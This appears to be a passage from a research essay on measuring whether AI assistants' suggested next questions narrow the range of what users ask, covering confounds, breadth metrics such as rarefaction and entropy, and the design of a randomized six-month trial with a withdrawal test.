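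Without this information, a fall in the number of subjects in a person's log has several possible explanations, including habit. A person who gets a good recipe from an assistant may return for recipes and never think of using it for anything else. Her log would then cover fewer subjects even if the assistant had never suggested a next step.

Learning what an assistant does well can have the same result. A user might find that it corrects code well but is unreliable about local restaurants, and go back to a search engine for restaurants. Her chat log would then cover one fewer subject, although she is still interested in food and has become better at choosing where to look.

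*Drop-out* changes who is left in the data. Suppose half of a service's users ask about six subjects a month and the other half about three, for an average of 4.5. If the first group leaves, the average falls to 3 without anyone's interests changing. If the second group leaves, it rises to 6, which could hide a real narrowing among those who stay. Hicke and Tomlinson avoided this problem by comparing each person's first and last quarters. But for people who stopped using Copilot, the last quarter came just before they left, when they may already have been losing interest.

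*Changing volume* may be the most serious problem for the Copilot result. The quarters contain similar numbers of active days, but not necessarily similar numbers of conversations. Someone who is equally likely to ask about any of ten subjects would cover an average of 6.5 in ten conversations and 5.2 in seven. A 30% drop in conversations would therefore lower the count by 20%, which is within the range Hicke and Tomlinson found, even though the person's interests are as broad as before. Researchers can correct for this, but the paper doesn't describe doing so. More use can likewise hide a narrowing of interests, and the people in the oracle study doubled their messages every year.

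These explanations don't rule out an effect of suggestions, because suggestions could work through some of them. If the gardener clicks on a suggested watering question every time she opens the assistant, asking about watering may become a habit. She might then type a watering question without being prompted, and the log would show it as typed.

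## How to measure a loss of breadth

Someone who looks into fewer subjects because of an assistant's suggestions may lose nothing. If overwatering turned the gardener's tomato leaves yellow, the watering questions solved her problem, and a question about viruses would have wasted her time. In foraging theory, ignoring a less profitable direction counts as good judgment, as it does in satisficing, an idea the economist Herbert Simon introduced in the 1950s. An evaluation of suggestions therefore needs to distinguish a loss from a sensible shortcut.

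### When a narrower search is a loss

Some philosophers study the norms of inquiry, or how people should go about finding things out. In *The Epistemic and the Zetetic*, Jane Friedman (2020) imagines someone who stands outside Grand Central Station for an hour, counting the windows of the Chrysler Building. She could learn a great deal about the street around her in that time, but she has to ignore almost all of it to get the count right. Friedman proposes that someone who wants to answer a question ought to take the necessary means to answering it. Following this principle sometimes means passing up knowledge that one could easily have had.

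Friedman thinks this principle belongs to epistemology, the theory of knowledge, and that it conflicts with the usual view that gaining knowledge is always permissible. Others disagree. *Should Epistemology Take the Zetetic Turn?* argues that norms of inquiry are practical, and *Inquiry and the epistemic* argues that they answer a different type of question than traditional epistemic norms do. An evaluator doesn't have to settle this dispute, because practical norms would also make the right amount of searching depend on what a person wants to find out.

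Friedman's principle suggests one criterion for a loss, which is that the person missed information relevant to her own goal. The gardener wanted to know whether a disease could spread to her peppers, but she spent twenty minutes reading about watering and didn't find out. The principle only applies to questions a person wants to answer, so it doesn't cover useful questions that never occurred to her. And if the suggestions made her forget about the disease, it is no longer clear that she is failing to do anything she should.

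These cases need a second criterion: whether the person would endorse having asked the question. Researchers could show her the question later and ask whether she wishes she had asked it. But almost any sensible question seems worth asking when she gives up nothing to ask it, so a stricter test would be to ask which of her actual questions she would have given up for it. Researchers could also mix in some irrelevant questions to identify people who say yes to everything.

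It is also unclear how thorough a person has to be. Friedman asks elsewhere whether an inquirer must use the best strategy for answering a question or whether a less good one is enough. If only the best strategy is enough, nearly every search falls short, with or without suggestions. A good-enough standard is more useful here. Under it, the gardener should find the actual cause and learn whether her peppers are at risk, but she needn't consider every plant disease.

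Researchers should decide what would count as a harmful loss of breadth before they see the results. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) recommends that long-term studies of AI specify what would count as an adverse change, and why, alongside the possible benefits. Otherwise, researchers could describe the same drop in the number of topics as lost curiosity or better focus, depending on which they expected.

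### Five measures

No single number captures both criteria, so an evaluation needs several measures.

| Measure | What researchers calculate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of a prepared list of aspects that a person looks into | Ignores anything missing from the list |
| Effective number of directions | 2^H, from the share of questions on each topic | Depends on how finely the labels divide topics |
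| Spread of queries | Average distance between the queries' vectors | Mixes differences in wording with differences in subject |
| Share of self-originated questions | Questions people formed themselves, divided by all questions | Falls when people click more, even if they type just as much |
| Convergence across users | Overlap between different people's topics | Doesn't show whether any one person's search is broad |

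*Coverage* comes closest to the first criterion, because researchers can tailor the list to a particular goal. Independent experts, or people who have had the same problem, should write the list. If the language model that makes the suggestions also writes the list, people will score well just for following its suggestions.

Calculating the effective number requires topic labels, but not a list of what people ought to ask. With labels as broad as those in the Copilot study, all of the gardener's questions would count as one topic. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) applied a related measure, Shannon diversity, to people's ChatGPT histories. The diversity of each person's topics rose steadily, with a marked rise after the release of GPT-4o in 2024. Copilot users showed the opposite trend. Neither study had a comparison group without suggestions, so we can't tell from either trend what effect suggestions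 have.

Distance from the centroid, a common measure of *spread*, tends to rise with the number of queries, which complicated the results for the chatbot with reminders. In their main analysis, Maier and colleagues instead measured each idea's distance from the centroid of all the others, which tends to fall as the number of ideas grows. For example, if every pair of queries has a cosine similarity of 0.4, someone with six queries scores 0.45 and someone with nine scores 0.42. The average distance between pairs of queries is 0.6 in both cases, so that measure is safer when people ask different numbers of questions.

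The *share of self-originated questions* can exaggerate displacement. In the news chatbot experiment, people with ranked suggestions typed about a third fewer questions, but the typed share of all questions fell from 100% to 11%, mostly because people clicked so many suggestions. Researchers should therefore report the number of self-originated questions as well as the share. They also need a rule for typed questions that closely match something on the screen, because excluding all of them would remove some that the person already had in mind.

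### Fewer questions or fewer interests

Most of these measures also change when a person just asks fewer questions. Suppose someone asks an assistant 60 questions on 16 topics in her first month, with 12 questions on each of four topics and one on each of the other 12. In her sixth month, she asks 30 questions on 10 topics. The number of topics has fallen by 38%, which could look like a serious narrowing even if she is only asking fewer questions.

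Ecologists have the same problem when they compare the number of species in a large sample and a small one. Their solution is *rarefaction*, which means calculating how many species a smaller random sample from the large one would contain. For topics, the formula is

expected topics = sum over topics of [1 − C(N − n_i, m) / C(N, m)]

N is the number of questions in the larger month, n_i is the number on topic i, m is the size of the smaller sample, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the probability that the sample contains no questions on topic i.

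Here N is 60 and m is 30. A topic with one question has a 50% chance of appearing in the sample, so the 12 small topics contribute 6 on average. The 4 topics with 12 questions each are almost certain to appear. Thirty questions drawn at random from the first month would therefore cover about 10 topics. She covered the same number in the sixth month, so she was asking fewer questions but they were no less varied.

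The effective number is also affected, though less. It is 8.2 in the first month. If she asks six questions on each of the four main topics and one on each of six others in the sixth month, it is 7.2, a fall of 13% even though her interests haven't changed.

Rarefaction is imprecise for one person. A random sample of 30 questions from her first month would usually cover between 7 and 13 topics, so her interests could have narrowed or widened somewhat without the comparison showing it. Averaging over hundreds of people solves this. The calculation also assumes that questions are independent, but people tend to ask several in a row about the same thing. Drawing whole conversations at random instead of single questions would account for this.

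Comparing only equal numbers of questions, as rarefaction does, can also hide a real loss. If suggestions lead people to end their searches early, they will ask fewer questions and learn about fewer things. Researchers should report the raw count to show how much people covered, along with the rarefied count to show how varied their questions were.

Researchers could apply this correction to existing data. Microsoft can't release the Copilot conversations, but Hicke and Tomlinson have published their code and labels for WildChat, so others could rarefy the counts of intents and domains in that dataset.

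### When everyone asks the same thing

Suggestions could lead different people to ask the same questions even if each person asks about more subjects. Most of the evidence on this kind of convergence comes from science, where papers and citations provide a long record. That evidence is about older search tools and AI in general, not assistants' suggestions.

James Evans (2008), in *Electronic Publication and the Narrowing of Science and Scholarship*, used a database of 34 million articles to study how citations changed as journals went online. He compared each journal with itself over time. Each additional year of back issues available free online was associated with a 14% drop in the number of different articles cited. He also measured how concentrated citations were, using the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squares of each article's share of citations. Ten more years of issues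 in commercial archives raised the predicted index from 0.088 to 0.105, equivalent to going from 11.4 equally cited articles to 9.5. Free access slightly reduced concentration within journals, so the evidence was mixed.

Evans suggested that search and hyperlinks take researchers quickly to the articles everyone else is citing, whereas people leafing through printed journals also saw articles they weren't looking for. Suggested next steps raise a similar worry, that making one option easier to follow reduces what else people notice.

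Larivière, Gingras and Archambault (2008), in *The decline in the concentration of citations, 1900–2007*, found that citations were becoming more evenly spread. In 1990, 24% of medical papers accounted for 80% of the citations that medical papers received within two years. By 2005, it took 33%. Natural science and engineering showed a similar change, and the Herfindahl index also fell. They warned that the index is very sensitive to the number of papers, and noted that citations became more concentrated during the world wars, when researchers published less.

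The two findings are compatible. Evans also found that researchers cited more articles each year, but he estimated that the number would have risen further if journals had stayed off the internet. Larivière and colleagues had no data on online availability and acknowledged that they couldn't test this directly, though they thought Evans's effect was either marginal or an artefact. Similarly, people who use assistants could explore more subjects every year and still explore fewer than they would have without suggestions, so a trial needs a group that doesn't see any.

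Evans later worked with Hao, Xu and colleagues on *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), a study of AI in the natural sciences. They identified the papers that used AI among 41.3 million published since 1980. For each field, they drew 1,000 papers that used AI and 1,000 that didn't, measured the distance from each sample's centroid to its farthest paper, and repeated this 1,000 times. Using samples of equal size serves the same purpose as rarefaction. The distance was 4.63% shorter for papers that used AI, and it was shorter in all six disciplines.

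A measure based on the farthest paper can depend on one unusual paper. Entropy doesn't have this weakness, and it was also lower for the papers that used AI. The difference may come from researchers using AI where there is plenty of data. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect, and much of their data predates chatbots.

They also found that an AI paper and the papers citing it covered 3.46% more ground than their non-AI equivalents. So research can spread further from each starting point while the field as a whole covers less. This may explain why *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that papers using AI tend to be more novel, since a paper can combine unusual ideas even if many others address the same problem.

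AI can also lead researchers to neglected subjects. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) studied AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. After its release, basic research on proteins whose structures had been unknown grew by 15–40% relative to research on proteins with known structures. AlphaFold made unexplored proteins easier to study, much as a suggestion that broadens a search makes an unfamiliar question easier to ask. Hill and Stein found no such shift in early drug development.

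The evidence from creative tasks is less encouraging. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) pooled six comparisons with 1,017 participants and found that ideas were 0.86 standard deviations less diverse when people had help from generative AI. Six comparisons are few and their results varied, but the 95% confidence interval, 0.40 to 1.33, excludes zero.

For questions, a simple measure of convergence is

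distinctness = 2^(H_group − average H of its members)

H_group is the entropy of everyone's questions combined, with each person given equal weight. Suppose three gardeners each divide their questions equally between two topics that neither of the others asks about. Each has an effective number of 2, the group has 6, and distinctness is 3, the highest value possible for three people. If suggestions then lead all three to divide their questions equally among the same four topics, each person's number rises to 4, but the group's falls to 4 and distinctness falls to 1. Because the maximum distinctness depends on the number of people, researchers should compare groups of equal size.

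### A six-month trial

A trial could test directly whether suggestions cause any of these changes:

1. Recruit people who are new to the assistant, if possible. Experienced users may already have habits that earlier suggestions encouraged.
2. Show nobody any suggestions for the first month, and record what people ask.
3. Randomly assign people to three groups. One continues without suggestions, one sees three that go deeper into the last answer, and one sees three that lead to other aspects or subjects.
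4. Log every suggestion shown, its position, and whether the person clicked, edited or ignored it.
5. Ask a random subsample to write down what they want to find out before they open the assistant.
6. Continue for four months.
7. In the sixth month, remove the suggestions for a random half of the people who had them.

The answers must be the same in all three groups. The assistant should write its answer without any closing offer, and a separate step should add the suggestions. Researchers should check samples of the answers for closing offers, because ChatGPT users have reported that these continue after they turn off suggestions. The deepening and widening suggestions should have the same length, number and position, so that those two groups differ only in where the suggestions lead.

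Bharadhwaj and Srivastava showed that complete logging is practical. Their browser extension recorded every icon displayed each time someone opened a new tab, not just the ones clicked. A trial should also record browsing outside the assistant for people who agree to it. In Iannelli and Ai's data, most people visit other web pages in the same session as an assistant, so a question missing from the chat may have been typed into a search engine.

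The written questions measure displacement most directly. Suppose people without suggestions ask 70% of the questions they wrote down, and people with deepening suggestions ask 55%. The suggestions then displaced about 15 of every 100 intended questions. The comparison is necessary because people also drop questions for good reasons, such as when an earlier answer already covers them. The result is a group average, so researchers still couldn't tell whether a particular gardener would have asked about the virus without the suggestions.

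Writing questions down may help people remember them, which would make displacement look smaller than it is. Only a subsample should write theirs down, so that researchers can check whether these people behave differently from the rest. The lists also leave out questions that would have occurred to someone only after reading an answer.

Researchers should also ask people about their experience, because suggestions could widen people's searches and still be unwelcome. Borah and colleagues asked whether an assistant's questions felt annoying, burdensome, invasive or unsafe.

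### Taking the suggestions away

In a *withdrawal test*, researchers remove suggestions after a period of use to see whether breadth recovers. Half of the people who had suggestions should keep them. If researchers removed them for everyone, as in the follow-up to the new tab experiment, they couldn't separate the effect of the removal from the effects of other changes that month, such as holidays or a new model.

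Experiments on creativity give some reason to think narrowing could last. *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024) randomly assigned 61 students to work with or without ChatGPT during a seven-day laboratory experiment, and followed up a month later. Students who had used ChatGPT lost the boost to their creativity when they worked without it, but their ideas remained more alike. In *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024), people who had seen strategies written by a language model also kept producing more similar ideas without its help. Both studies concern how similar different people's ideas are, not the range of one person's questions. In the browser experiment, by contrast, most of the lost exploration returned within one session.

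The timing of any recovery, together with the written questions, would help to identify the cause.

| Explanation | While people see suggestions | After researchers remove them |
|---|---|---|
| Part-set cueing | People forget questions they wrote down, even if they can't click the suggestions | Their own questions return almost at once |
| An easier path | People remember their questions but click something else | Their own questions return almost at once |
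| Habit | The loss grows over the months | Their own questions return slowly or not at all |
| Useful focus | People ask about fewer topics but reach their goals just as well, and don't regret what they skipped | Any extra topics add little of value to them |
| No effect | Rarefied breadth and intended questions closely match the group without suggestions | Nothing changes |

To separate the effect of cueing from that of an easier path, researchers could adapt the test with unclickable pictures proposed for the new tab page. After an answer, they could show some people suggestions that don't respond to clicks and show others none, then compare how many of the questions they had written down each group can still list.

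A person's questions may also stay narrow because, after four months of deepening questions, she knows enough about her subject and has no reason to return to its other aspects. To check this, researchers could give everyone the same unfamiliar subject in the last month, with no suggestions. The narrowness should carry over to the new subject only if it has become a habit.

It would also help to compare suggestions that go deeper into a topic with suggestions that lead to other topics. If only the people shown deepening suggestions explore fewer topics, the loss of breadth depends on where the suggestions lead. If both groups ask fewer of the questions they had intended to ask, ready-made questions displace people's own regardless of where they lead, and widening suggestions just replace those questions with a more varied set.

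No published evaluation seems to combine random assignment to different suggestions, months of use and a withdrawal test, but studies from 2026 have done parts of this. Xie and Qi measured how much widening suggestions increased the number of categories and entropy, but only in a single sitting. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which everyone answered questions without the assistant straight after a task. The experiment tested whether people could explain a problem and recall facts, not what they chose to ask.

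### Sample size, drop-out and privacy

Such a trial would need hundreds of people per group. Suppose the effective number of directions has a standard deviation of 3 between people, and a difference of 0.5 would matter. The number needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference is

n = 15.7 × (3 / 0.5)^2 ≈ 565

If people's breadth in the first month has a correlation of 0.6 with their later breadth, adjusting for it lowers the required sample size to about 360. Correcting for three comparisons between groups raises it to about 480. These figures depend on the assumed standard deviation, which researchers should estimate from a pilot study.

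Drop-out would further raise the number of participants needed. About 20% of participants left the browser experiment, which required little effort, and at that rate each group would need to start with 600 people. In the diary experiment by Mittal and colleagues, only 14 of the 40 people assigned to ChatGPT finished, and at that rate each group would need about 1,370. To limit drop-out, a trial should rely mainly on automatic logs, with short questionnaires for a subsample.

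If more people leave one group than another, those who remain may no longer be comparable. Suppose 80% of people stay in the group without suggestions and 72% in the deepening group. Researchers can compare the groups twice, once after removing the broadest tenth of those who stayed without suggestions and once after removing the narrowest tenth instead. The average effect on people who would have stayed in either group should lie between the two results, as long as the suggestions never persuade anyone to stay who would otherwise have left. If the two results are far apart, drop-out has made the trial inconclusive.

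A "no effect" result also needs a narrow confidence interval. If the measured difference is 0.1 directions, a 95% interval from −0.2 to 0.4 would rule out a change of 0.5, but one from −0.9 to 1.1 would not.

Months of questions reveal a lot about a person's health, money and relationships. Hicke and Tomlinson used software to remove personal details, kept the conversations on secure computers, and reported only averages over more than 200 people. Bharadhwaj and Srivastava kept logs on participants' own devices until the study ended and let them delete entries. Deletions could lower measured breadth, because people are most likely to remove unusual or embarrassing subjects. But this should affect all groups about equally.

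For even more privacy, software on the person's own device could label the topics and send researchers only the labels and whether each question was typed or clicked. But nobody could later correct the labels or split them into narrower topics. Researchers should also tell participants that the assistant's features will change during the study, even if they don't say which change interests them.

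### Why simulated users can't settle it

Researchers could avoid much of this trouble by using language models to simulate users. According to *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems*, researchers can't repeat an experiment with real people exactly, because people learn and get tired, but they can test any number of designs on simulated users under the same conditions at low cost.

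Simulated users don't yet behave much like people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that, in customer conversations, 49.0% of the messages GPT-4o wrote as a user were polite, compared with 15.3% of real people's. Another model, trained to imitate users, put nearly twice as many specific details, such as ID numbers, into each message as people did. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites several studies in which ordinary chatbots playing users were predictable and cooperative. A cooperative simulated user might well accept suggestions that a real person would ignore.

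Simulated users that behave more like real ones may help measure a loss of breadth. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compares the whole range of behaviour among real and simulated users instead of checking single replies. This matters for breadth because each simulated message could be convincing even if all the simulated users ask the same things.

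The more basic difficulty is that a simulator needs a rule for how people respond to suggestions, which is what the trial is meant to find out. With the softmax, simulated users will neglect their own ideas if the designer makes suggestions very attractive, and will mostly ignore the suggestions if she makes them less attractive. A language model simulating a user has no such explicit rule, but it doesn't forget a question the way a person does, because an instruction to ask about a virus stays in its context throughout the conversation.

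Researchers could still use simulated users to prepare a trial. They could simulate a thousand users who stop asking a known share of their own questions after seeing suggestions, add realistic dropout and changes in how often people ask, and check whether the planned analysis recovers that share.
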